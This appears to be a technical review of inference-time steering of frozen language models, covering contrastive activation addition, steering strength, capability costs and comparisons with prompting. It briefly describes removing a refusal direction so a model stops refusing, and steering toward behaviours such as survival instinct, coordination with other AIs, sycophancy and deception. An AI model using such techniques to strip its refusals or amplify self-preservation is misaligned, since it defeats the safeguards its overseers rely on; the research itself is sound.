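# Steering frozen language models at inference time: feedback, stored state, capability costs and transfer across model sizes

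## What it means to guide a language model without changing its weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same each time the model runs. Developers who want different behaviour usually change the weights by training the model further, on new examples or with rewards for the answers people prefer. Inference-time steering leaves the weights unchanged, so researchers call the model frozen. While the model generates text, its operator instead changes the prompt, the intermediate values the network computes, the stored record of earlier text, or the final word probabilities.

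The appeal is mostly practical. An operator can switch the guidance off, turn it up or down, and serve many variants from one copy of the model. Preparing the guidance can also take little computing time. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), preparing a steering vector for Llama 2, an open model family from Meta, took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. However, guidance that changes one behaviour can damage unrelated abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that no method it tested for changing a model's internal numbers beat a well-written prompt on the overall balance of effect and side effects.

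### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, the version with seven billion weights, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token's vector on its own. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's activation at that layer. If an operator adds a vector at layer 13, it stays in the sum that every later layer computes from, unless one of those layers adds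 something opposite that cancels it.

Attention needs some storage. For every token, each layer computes a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the layer compares a third vector, the new token's query, with the keys of the earlier tokens, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The earlier keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software keeps them in an attention cache instead of computing them again. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, write the whole process as a recurrence:

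o(t+1), H(t+1) = LM(x(t), H(t))

Here x(t) is the current token, H(t) is the cache and o(t+1) is the last layer's output vector. An output matrix turns o(t+1) into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then gives a token with logit z a probability of e^z divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the new token.

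### Four places where guidance can enter

Prompting is the most familiar way to guide a frozen model, and the only one that requires no access beyond sending text. An operator can put instructions, worked examples or notes from earlier tasks before the user's question. But because words are discrete, the operator cannot strengthen an instruction by an exact amount, such as 10%. Prefix-tuning is a partial remedy, which *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) describes as training continuous parameters that take the place of words before the text. Each new purpose needs its own trained prefix.

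A second method is to change the model's activations, most often by adding a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer. This requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means open weights or a provider willing to expose them, but it lets the operator adjust the strength of the steering continuously.

Another way to guide a model is to change the keys and values stored in its attention cache. This alters what later tokens draw from the earlier text but leaves the text itself unchanged. Dathathri and colleagues chose to modify the cache because future predictions depend on the past only through it, and they describe the resulting changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

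The logits come last, and softmax converts them to probabilities. If three candidate words have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to the second word's logit changes these to about 47%, 47% and 6%. This doesn't affect any layer's computation for the current word, but the word that the software draws becomes part of the text and so enters all later computation.

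These entry points are where the operator makes the change, but the effects spread beyond them. A prompt fills the cache with keys and values. An activation edit at layer 13 alters the keys and values that later layers compute and store, so it also affects future tokens through the cache. Dathathri and colleagues deliberately combined two entry points. After shifting the cache, they raised the steered probabilities to a power between 0.8 and 0.95, raised the unsteered ones to one minus that power, and multiplied the two to keep the text close to what the original model would plausibly write.

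### Steering vectors from contrasting examples

Work on steering activations grew out of earlier work on controlled text generation. The Plug and Play method, published in 2020, used a small classifier or a list of topic words to push GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, towards a topic or sentiment, but it had to compute gradients (the direction of change that most raises the classifier's score) for every token. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues showed that fixed vectors could steer a frozen model, though they still used gradient descent to find each vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) avoided this search. Its method, Activation Addition, runs the model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it processes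 a new prompt. On GPT-2 XL, a vector for weddings raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. Panickssery and colleagues found that a single pair did not work consistently across behaviours, so they averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. They posted this method, contrastive activation addition, in December 2023 and published it in 2024. Much of the later research builds on it or compares new methods against it.

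Their pairs are multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. The model processes the question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and the researchers record the activation at the letter. For N such questions, the steering vector at a given layer is

v = (1/N) × the sum over i of [h⁺(i) − h⁻(i)]

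where h⁺(i) is the activation for question i with the answer that shows the behaviour and h⁻(i) the activation with the opposite answer.

A simplified model shows why this might isolate a behaviour. Suppose each activation is the sum of s(i), which comes from the question; b⁺ or b⁻, which comes from the behaviour; and noise. Subtracting the two activations for one question removes s(i), because it appears in both, and averaging over many questions shrinks the noise. This leaves b⁺ − b⁻, the direction from the opposite of the behaviour to the behaviour. The subtraction also matters in practice. *Activation Addition*, the first version of the paper by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, reports that adding the positive prompt's activation alone is less effective.

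The average also keeps any other consistent difference within the pairs. The answer letter is an obvious candidate, and Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter. The letter cancels only if the answer that shows the behaviour is A about as often as it is B. Separation by behaviour appeared later in the network, about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat it appeared abruptly at layer 10. A vector from an earlier layer would therefore contain rather little information about the behaviour.

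The examples need not come in pairs. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) takes the mean activation over a dataset with the wanted property and subtracts the mean over a sample of training text. With paired data, subtracting the means gives the same vector as averaging the differences between pairs. With unpaired data, the question-specific parts no longer cancel one by one, and any systematic difference between the datasets, such as topic or length, can end up in the vector.

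The length of v also depends on how closely the differences agree in direction. If every pair gives the same difference, the average is as long as the individual differences. Two differences of length 1 at right angles average to a vector of length 0.71, and two opposite ones average to zero. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this agreement in 36 datasets by comparing the length of the individual differences with the length of their average. A researcher who multiplies every vector by the same number therefore unintentionally steers more strongly toward behaviours whose examples agree.

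### Adding a direction and removing one

Addition changes an activation h into

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour. Methods differ over which tokens receive the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues add it at a subset of positions, aligned with the start of the prompt in their main examples, and the mean-centring method adds it at the final position only.

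Removal takes a direction out of the activation:

h' = h − r rᵀh

Here r is a vector of length 1, and rᵀh is the dot product of r and h, which measures how far h extends along r. The formula subtracts r times this number from h. Multiplying the result by rᵀ gives rᵀh − rᵀh = 0, so the result has no component along r, and applying the formula again changes nothing.

Adding a direction r moves every activation by the same amount, whereas removing r erases whatever the activations had along it, including the differences between them. For example, take r = (1, 0) and the activations (3, 4) and (10, 4). Adding 2r turns them into (5, 4) and (12, 4), which are still seven units apart. Removing r turns both into (0, 4). The removal formula requires r to have length 1. With r = (2, 0), it would turn (3, 4) into (−9, 4), a large push in the opposite direction.

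Removing a direction from a model's activations can test whether a behavior depends on it. If the model stops refusing once a researcher removes a direction r, its refusals depended on something along r, at least for the prompts tested. But removal sets the component along r to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If harmless prompts produce activations that extend 5 units along r, removal also moves those activations away from normal and may cause side effects that have little to do with refusal.

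### Relative strength

The effect of a steering strength of 2 depends on the length of v and the length of the activation v is added to. An added vector of length 10 is 10% as long as an activation of length 100, but only 2.5% as long as one of length 400. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by about 5.7 degrees in the first case and 1.4 degrees in the second. The angle matters most because transformers of this kind rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer computes from it.

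Activation lengths of 100 and 400 can easily occur in the same model. Panickssery and colleagues note that the residual stream generally grows exponentially from layer to layer. At 5% growth per layer, an activation of length 100 would reach about 400 after 28 layers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that activations are also longer in larger models. A researcher who uses the same raw strength on a small and a large model may therefore conclude that the large one resists steering, when the push was just smaller relative to its activations.

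Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the remedy formally. He first rescales the vectors for all behaviours at a layer to their common average length m, which deals with the accident that some behaviours yield longer vectors. He then measures r, the average length of unsteered activations at that layer (a number here, unrelated to the direction r above), and computes

relative strength = |α| × m / r

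With m = 10, a relative strength of 20% requires α = 2 where activations have length 100 and α = 8 where they have length 400.

Averaging activation lengths hides differences in a vector's relative strength between tokens. If typical activations at a layer have length 100, a vector of length 10 has a relative strength of 10%, but this rises to 20% for a token whose activation has length 50. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the added vector's length to a fraction of each token's activation length. It tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The paper calls this fraction α, which Raj uses for the raw multiplier, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing strengths across papers.

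Relative strength makes interventions comparable, but interventions of equal relative strength can still have different effects, since a layer may not use the steering direction. Steering studies therefore still search each model for an operating point, a combination of layer and strength. In Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They used the same multiplier at every layer and acknowledge that this could have skewed which layer looked best, because activations grow with depth.

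### Open loop, closed loop and how long state lasts

Adding a fixed vector is open-loop guidance. The operator chooses the vector and its strength in advance, and neither changes in response to what the model is already doing. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, because the same strength can lead to different amounts of a behaviour depending on how much of it the context has already produced.

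Closed-loop guidance measures the model's current state, compares it with a target value called the setpoint, and computes the push from the difference. Suppose the setpoint is 5 units along some direction. A controller that corrects the whole error adds 2 to an activation at 3 and subtracts 4 from an activation at 9. A fixed push of 2 would leave these activations at 5 and 11. If the controller measures the wrong quantity, it will hold that quantity steady instead of the intended one.

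Some methods fall between the two. Yang and colleagues tested one with a learned gate that computes the strength for each token from its activation, so it responds to the model's state but has no explicit setpoint. Plug and Play, an early feedback method, also lacks an explicit setpoint. At every token, a classifier scores how strongly the text shows the wanted attribute, and the method shifts the cache in the direction that raises this score, usually in three to ten small steps, before recomputing the logits. Removal could even count as a crude controller with a setpoint of zero, since it measures the component along r and cancels it.

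In this literature, "state" can mean information kept for one token, for one reply or across requests. While the model processes a single token, a controller can carry a running total of its errors from one layer to the next and then discard it. State that lasts for one reply is usually in the attention cache. In Plug and Play, for example, the shifted keys and values influence every later token until the reply ends and the software clears the cache. Persistent state remains after the request ends, and the operator loads it again for the next task. It may consist of text notes, stored activation changes or a saved cache.

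A steering vector stored on disk works more like a setting than persistent state if nothing that happens in one request changes what the next request receives. This distinction matters when a study claims that a frozen model "learns" from experience. That claim requires information from earlier tasks to reach later ones, but a fixed vector or a longer prompt can produce similar final scores without it.

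### Three meanings of transfer

Many steering experiments use small models, which need little compute and which researchers can inspect, in the hope that the results will hold for larger ones. Researchers use "transfer" to mean at least three different things.

In the weakest sense of transfer, only the method carries over between model sizes. Researchers run the same contrasting examples through the larger model and compute a new vector from it. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) does this for refusal on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, computing a new vector for every layer and testing every layer in each model. Raj likewise extracts vectors separately on each of four models. Success with these recomputed vectors is evidence that the method generalises, but not that the small model's vector would have worked in the large one.

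Moving the vector itself to another model is harder. Activations have 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5 7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a vector from the first can't be added directly to the second. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width, but they were trained separately, so entry 200 need not play the same role in both. Researchers therefore have to map the vector from one activation space to the other, typically with a map fitted to the activations that both models produce on the same texts. Closely related models are an exception. Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model and added them, without any map, to the chat model that Meta had trained from it. The effect carried over to a significant extent, especially between layers 10 and 15. This is encouraging for models with a common ancestor, but it is weak evidence about models of different sizes, which start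 from different random weights.

A small model can also guide a large one during generation by adjusting only its output probabilities. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* describes GeDi, a 2021 method that trains small language models to write text of a given class. GeDi raises a candidate token's probability in the large model if the small model assigns that token a higher probability under the wanted class than under the unwanted one. The models can differ in width, depth and training, but they need a common vocabulary or a way to translate between vocabularies, and the small model has to run alongside the large one for every token.

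## How far a fixed steering vector can be pushed

Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced contrastive activation addition, first tried a wide range of steering strengths, then narrowed it because strong steering made Llama 2's open-ended answers worse. They concluded that steering within the narrower range did little harm to general ability. They tested this on 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, rewritten to have two answer options each. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. Adding or subtracting a vector for any of seven behaviours at a strength of 1 gave averages from 0.57 to 0.65. But guessing would give 0.50, so the worst of these vectors removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing.

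Raj replaces this informal choice of range with a rule. He sets a limit on how much ability the model may lose, finds the strongest behavioural effect within that limit, and checks on new questions whether the effect persists and the loss stays within the limit.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

The study covers four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It uses the seven behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues: agreeing with the user (sycophancy), refusing requests, making things up (hallucination), accepting correction or shutdown (corrigibility), trying to stay in operation (survival instinct), preferring immediate rewards (myopic reward) and coordinating with other AI systems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reproduces a typical question on myopic reward, in which the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars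 after a week.

Raj splits the questions for each behaviour into three sets, one to build the vector, one to choose the setting and one for the final test. These sets have 900, 300 and 300 questions for sycophancy, but only 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility. To score a behaviour, Raj applies softmax to the logits of only the two possible answers and averages the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. If steering raises this average from 0.50 to 0.62, the gain is 0.12. When the aim is to suppress the behaviour, the gain is the amount by which the average falls.

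Raj first chooses the layer, based only on the model's behaviour. He adds the vector at each layer with strengths of 1 and −1 and finds the layer where the two scores differ most. He then tests the nine layers around it at strengths from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5, and keeps the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. This procedure selected layers 11–16 of 32 in the two Llama models and Mistral, and layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen2.5, which are deeper in the network.

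With the layer fixed, Raj gives each direction the strength that produces the largest gain while staying within the capability limit. Zero is always a candidate, so the procedure can return the unsteered model if no other strength qualifies. He then freezes the layer and strength, regardless of later results.

Choosing the layer before measuring capability keeps the search small, but it would miss any neighbouring layer that gives a slightly weaker effect with much less damage to capability. The results therefore show how far a vector can be pushed when settings are chosen this way. A joint search over layers and strengths might go further.

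### Why the limit uses a lower confidence bound

Three benchmarks measure capability during selection: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). The steered and unsteered models both answer the same 1,400 to 1,500 questions from each. A true accuracy loss of 1.5 percentage points could easily, by chance, show up as a measured loss of only 0.5 points on 1,500 questions. A rule that rejects only strengths with a measured loss above, say, 1 point could therefore accept one whose true loss is larger.

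Raj therefore uses a pessimistic estimate. For each benchmark k, he resamples the questions 10,000 times, recomputes the change in accuracy each time, and takes the lower end of the resulting 95% confidence interval, L_k(α). A strength α passes the limit ε if

min over k of L_k(α) ≥ −ε

so the worst of the three benchmarks decides.

Suppose steering changes the outcome on 105 of 1,500 questions, with 60 going from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 15 questions, or 1 percentage point. The standard error of this change is about 0.7 points, so its lower bound is about −2.3 points. The steering setting would therefore pass if the limit on accuracy loss were 3 points, but fail if it were 1 point.

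Now suppose that the model loses 50 correct answers and gains 50. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the lower bound is about −1.3 points, so the setting still fails the 1-point limit. With 1,500 questions and no net loss, steering can change the outcome on at most about 58 questions and still pass. A 3-point limit allows more than 500. The settings that fail the 1-point limit are therefore mostly those that change many answers in either direction, whether or not they make the model worse. Raj acknowledges that low survival at this limit may reflect the conservative bounds as well as real damage.

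### What survived on new questions

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 combinations at each capability limit. With a limit of 1 point, the procedure returned the unsteered model for 32 combinations and chose a nonzero steering strength for the other 24. Of those 24, 23 still had a clear behavioural effect on the held-out questions, but only 9 stayed within the capability limit on new benchmark questions. All 9 also kept their effect, so 37.5% of the 24 passed both tests. At 3 points, 55 combinations had a nonzero strength and 40 of them (72.7%) passed both tests. At 5 points, all 56 had a nonzero strength and 43 (76.8%) passed. As a share of all 56 combinations, the success rates are 16%, 71% and 77%, which makes the 1-point limit look even more restrictive.

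One reason a setting can pass the capability test once and fail it on new questions is that the procedure favours strong effects. It therefore tends to select strengths close to the limit, where some settings passed only by chance on the selection questions. The second test is also slightly harder to pass for ARC-Challenge, because it has 1,172 questions instead of 1,418, which alone makes the confidence interval about 10% wider.

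The behavioural effects were much more stable. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the mean gain was 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the held-out ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945, so the settings that steered best on the selection questions also tended to steer best on the held-out ones. This is strong evidence that the effects carry over to new questions of the same kind, but weaker evidence that they carry over to other kinds, because both sets of questions came from the same pool.

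Survival also differed between models. At 1 point, 4 of Mistral's 5 nonzero settings survived and none of Llama 2's 3 did. At 3 points, survival was lowest for Mistral (8 of 14) and highest for Qwen2.5 (12 of 14). These counts are too small to rank the models. They also can't show an effect of scale, because Raj chose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to keep size nearly constant.

### Whether the direction matters

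Any large enough push might shift a model's answers, so Raj compares each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control vector, using 20 vectors of each kind. The first kind points in a random direction and has the same length as the real vector. The second comes from the same contrasting examples, but a coin flip decides which answer in each pair counts as showing the behaviour. The third also points in a random direction, but is scaled until it disturbs the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does, to within 10%. Raj measures this disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

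The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while all three kinds of control averaged close to zero. The real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls in about 96% of individual settings for random directions, 84% for output-matched directions and 72.5% for shuffled labels. In Llama 3.1, the figure for shuffled labels was only 53%.

The weaker result for shuffled labels probably arises because random labels rarely balance exactly, so a little of the true direction remains in the shuffled average, with a random sign. Raj then scales this short average up to the length of the real vector, which magnifies whatever remains. Some shuffled vectors will therefore steer fairly well and others will steer backwards, but their average effect stays near zero. The controls support the claim that the learned direction causes the effect, though they don't show that it is the only direction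 that could.

Steering one behaviour also changed others. Raj added each behaviour's vector at a relative strength of 20% and measured the remaining six. The average change peaked at about 0.036, roughly two-fifths of the way through the network. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to change each other's behaviours the same way, but the rank correlation was only 0.29, so comparing vectors is a poor substitute for testing the side effects directly.

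### Losses outside the protected tests

Steering that stays within the limit on three benchmarks can still harm abilities they don't measure. Raj took the settings from the 3-point limit and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected tests. He used only 64 problems per setting, so the average is more informative than any single result. Only 14 of the 56 settings had a decrease whose confidence interval excluded zero.

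He also measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the next token, so lower is better. Perplexity rose by 6.63% on average, and it rose more in settings with a higher relative strength (rank correlation 0.819).

A plausible reason for the large mathematics loss is that the answers are long. An MMLU answer takes a single token, while a GSM8K solution takes many, and the software adds the vector at each one. A small disturbance then has many chances to cause an error, and later steps build on that error.

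The behavioural effects also weakened on unfamiliar questions. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. Steering changed sycophancy as intended in 14 of 16 combinations of model, direction and topic, but the change was clear in only 9. Among the nine combinations with a clear gain on their original topic, the median kept 46.5% of that gain on the other topic. In one case with Mistral, steering against sycophancy on political questions slightly increased it. The hallucination vectors did better on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where 7 of 8 settings had a clear effect in the intended direction.

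Free-form replies were the hardest test. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how much of a behaviour it showed, without being told which replies came from steered models. Raj did not check these scores against human ratings.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
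| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Hallucination increased whichever way Raj steered, possibly because the disturbance itself led to more false statements. These averages also leave out the worst failures, because before scoring Raj excluded the prompts on which Llama 3.1 did not finish its reply within 4,096 tokens. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when steering away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when steering towards hallucination.

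### The rise and fall of a trait

Raj uses strengths of at most 2, and most of his frozen settings are deliberately mild. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used strengths from 1 to 20 to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at layer 15. The behaviours included personality traits, personas such as a pirate, harmful tendencies such as deception, writing styles, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the target behaviour, how coherent it was, and how relevant it was to the question.

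As steering strength increased, the trait score rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped steadily from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths, so even the settings with the most visible trait had lost some quality. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompted models. A few behaviours, mostly formatting, benefited from stronger steering. The paper does not give relative strengths, so its values of 1 to 20 can't be placed on Raj's scale.

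The differences between types of behaviour are harder to interpret, because the paper's two tests rank them differently. Bas and Novak report that personas and writing styles peaked highest in the strength tests, with personality traits lower, but in their final comparison personality traits score 90.8 and personas only 67.1. Public figures do worst in both, and Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can shift a model's disposition but cannot supply biographical knowledge. They also report that steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points compared with prompting, which they treat as a safety concern. Raj's free-form results are a reason for some caution here, because a model may produce false statements simply because its text is breaking down.

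The evidence is mixed on whether an operator can predict from the vector how well a behaviour will respond. Bas and Novak found no correlation between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the resulting trait score (r = −0.045). But they describe this separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, so it isn't clear what the result rules out. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that better separation predicts more reliable steering, measuring separation along the steering direction and accounting for the examples' spread.

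The usable strength also seems to depend on how many examples the vector is built from. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples kept improving as the strength increased. This might be because averaging more examples reduces noise. Going from 10 examples to 100 cuts the random error by a factor of about three, so a strong push causes less movement in irrelevant directions.

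### Why strong steering degrades text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar rise and fall for individual words. They analyse a simplified model that turns each context directly into logits and has learned its training probabilities perfectly. For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts with the wanted concept minus its average in contexts without it. Steering then changes the word's probability p(z) to

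p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / sum over all words w of p(w) e^(αM(w))

Suppose three words have M values of 2, 1 and 0 and start with probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%. At a strength of 2, these become about 26%, 32% and 43%. At a strength of 4, they are 84%, 14% and 3%. The middle word gains probability at first because it fits the concept, but then loses it to the first word, which fits better. In general, a word gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the words the model is likely to choose, and that average rises with strength. Eventually a few extreme words take nearly all the probability, and the model can no longer produce varied text.

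According to the same analysis, weak steering raises the model's average prediction loss on its training data in proportion to α², so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the added loss. This supports starting with small strengths, but any steering adds some loss. All eleven language models tested on a million tokens of web text showed this pattern around zero. Higher loss on general text doesn't imply worse performance on every task, which is consistent with the slight MMLU improvements that some vectors produced in Llama 2.

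At very high strengths, the loss stops growing because the output no longer depends on the prompt. A vector at right angles to an activation turns it by 45 degrees at a relative strength of 100% and by 79 degrees at 500%, and after the model rescales the result, mostly the vector's direction remains. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words for a "joy" vector included "happiness" and "laughter" whatever the prompt was. In some models and layers, punctuation dominated instead. This may help explain why the trait eventually fades in the ratings of Bas and Novak, since strings of punctuation don't express a trait.

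*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's normal activations occupy a limited region of activation space, and that later layers can process only this region reliably. A steering vector moves activations in a straight line, so a strong enough push takes them outside the region. To separate the wanted effect from the damage, the paper uses pairs of answers, one with the concept and one with its opposite. The ratio of their probabilities measures preference, and the sum measures what the paper calls utility. For example, if the probabilities change from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.09 and 0.01, preference rises from 3:1 to 9:1 while utility falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

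In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference at first changed steadily with steering strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides. Curves based on the proposed geometry fitted these results closely, but this only modestly supports the explanation, because the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters and the researchers inferred the distance from the normal region instead of measuring it. Utility can also fall when the model prefers a third answer that is just as good.

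Much like Raj, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend ruling out strengths at which the output clearly degenerates, then maximising the concept's presence in the output within a limit on lost quality. Their theory also implies that the best strength differs from prompt to prompt, which a fixed vector can't accommodate. A strength that barely affects one prompt may already damage the reply to another. For some prompts, no positive strength helps. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering moved a substantial share of inputs in the wrong direction, and steering those inputs harder would probably make the error worse.

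## Steering compared with prompting

An operator who wants cheerful replies can ask for them in the prompt or add a vector to the model's activations. Prompting is much less work, so steering is worth the extra effort only if it has a stronger effect or does less damage for the same effect.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In each test, the model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work a given concept into its reply, even if the two have nothing to do with each other. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then gives the reply 0, 1 or 2 points for how clearly the concept appears (C), how closely the reply relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

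score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero.

Prompting outperformed the steering methods in the benchmark, mostly by a wide margin. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scores for steering at layer 20. Prompting scored 0.73 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.08 on Gemma 2 9B. Difference-of-means vectors, like those of Panickssery and colleagues, scored 0.18 and 0.32. ReFT-r1, which uses a trained direction, scored 0.51 and 0.63.

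The harmonic mean lowers the score sharply when the concept is missing, but less for other faults. A fluent reply that answers the instruction well but shows the concept weakly (C = 1, I = 2) scores 1.5, the same as one that shows the concept clearly but barely relates to the instruction (C = 2, I = 1), although most users would probably prefer the first. The judge is also imprecise. Yang and colleagues report that in AxBench's own check, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about the same as the correlation between human raters (0.57). Averaging over thousands of replies removes random errors, but not a consistent bias toward one style of reply.

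### Eleven measures of side effects

AxBench looks for damage only in the replies that are supposed to contain the concept. Yang and colleagues keep its concept score as their measure of target effect, using ten instructions for each of 500 concepts, and add tests of unrelated abilities. Their suite, SteerScope, has eleven side-effect measures:

| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency |
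| Following instructions | Relevance to the instruction; obedience to explicit rules that a program can check (IFEval) |
| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU; language understanding (SuperGLUE); easy mathematics problems (MATH) |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA |
| Social bias | Bias when a passage leaves the answer open; bias when it settles the answer (both BBQ) |
| Safety | Compliance with harmful requests; refusal of harmless ones |

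For measure j and steering strength α, the loss is

d_j(α) = (x_j(0) − x_j(α)) / s_j

where x_j is the average score and s_j the length of the scale, which is 2 for the judge's scores and 1 for the others. The sign flips for measures on which a lower score is better, such as bias. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven losses. A composite of 0.12 could therefore mean a loss of 12 percentage points on every measure, or 33 points on four measures and none on the other seven.

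The suite covers 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. For the main prompting baseline, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a short prompt for each concept. This prompt preceded every task and stayed the same, unlike prompts that accumulate lessons from earlier tasks. The simpler baseline used one sentence for all concepts, an instruction that the model must include the concept even if the result makes no sense.

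### Prompting remained undominated

On both Gemma models, no activation method had both a stronger target effect and smaller side effects than the written prompts at any strength that Yang and colleagues tried. A-PSR came closest. It is a version of the gated method from the first section that adds a learned direction at every layer, and its training uses the same written prompts as the baseline, so it partly imitates prompting. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

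However, prompting did not outperform A-PSR on every measure either, because A-PSR made the model express the concept more strongly. Results for 50 concepts on the 9B model, with English instructions, show the trade-off. Changes are measured against the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in AxBench score |
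|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Blunt instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

A-PSR has the best AxBench score, but it loses about five times as much relevance as the written prompt. Output from the blunt instruction expresses the concept slightly more than output from A-PSR, but loses far more relevance. Rewording a prompt seems able to change the strength of its effect, but only in coarse steps. On these measures, an operator who needs the concept to be very prominent might reasonably choose A-PSR over either prompt. The difference-of-means vector compares poorly with the written prompt, since it loses nearly ten times as much relevance and has less than half the effect.

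To test whether the conclusion depended on giving all eleven measures equal weight, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, the written prompt remained undominated in 99.8% of draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. An operator who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a steering method that is better in both respects. The comparison also gives adjustable methods some advantage, because each has several chances to beat a single prompt and none has to pass a held-out test like the one in Raj's capability-limited selection. This makes the finding that none of them dominated the prompt more convincing, though the evidence comes from two models in one family and a rather artificial task.

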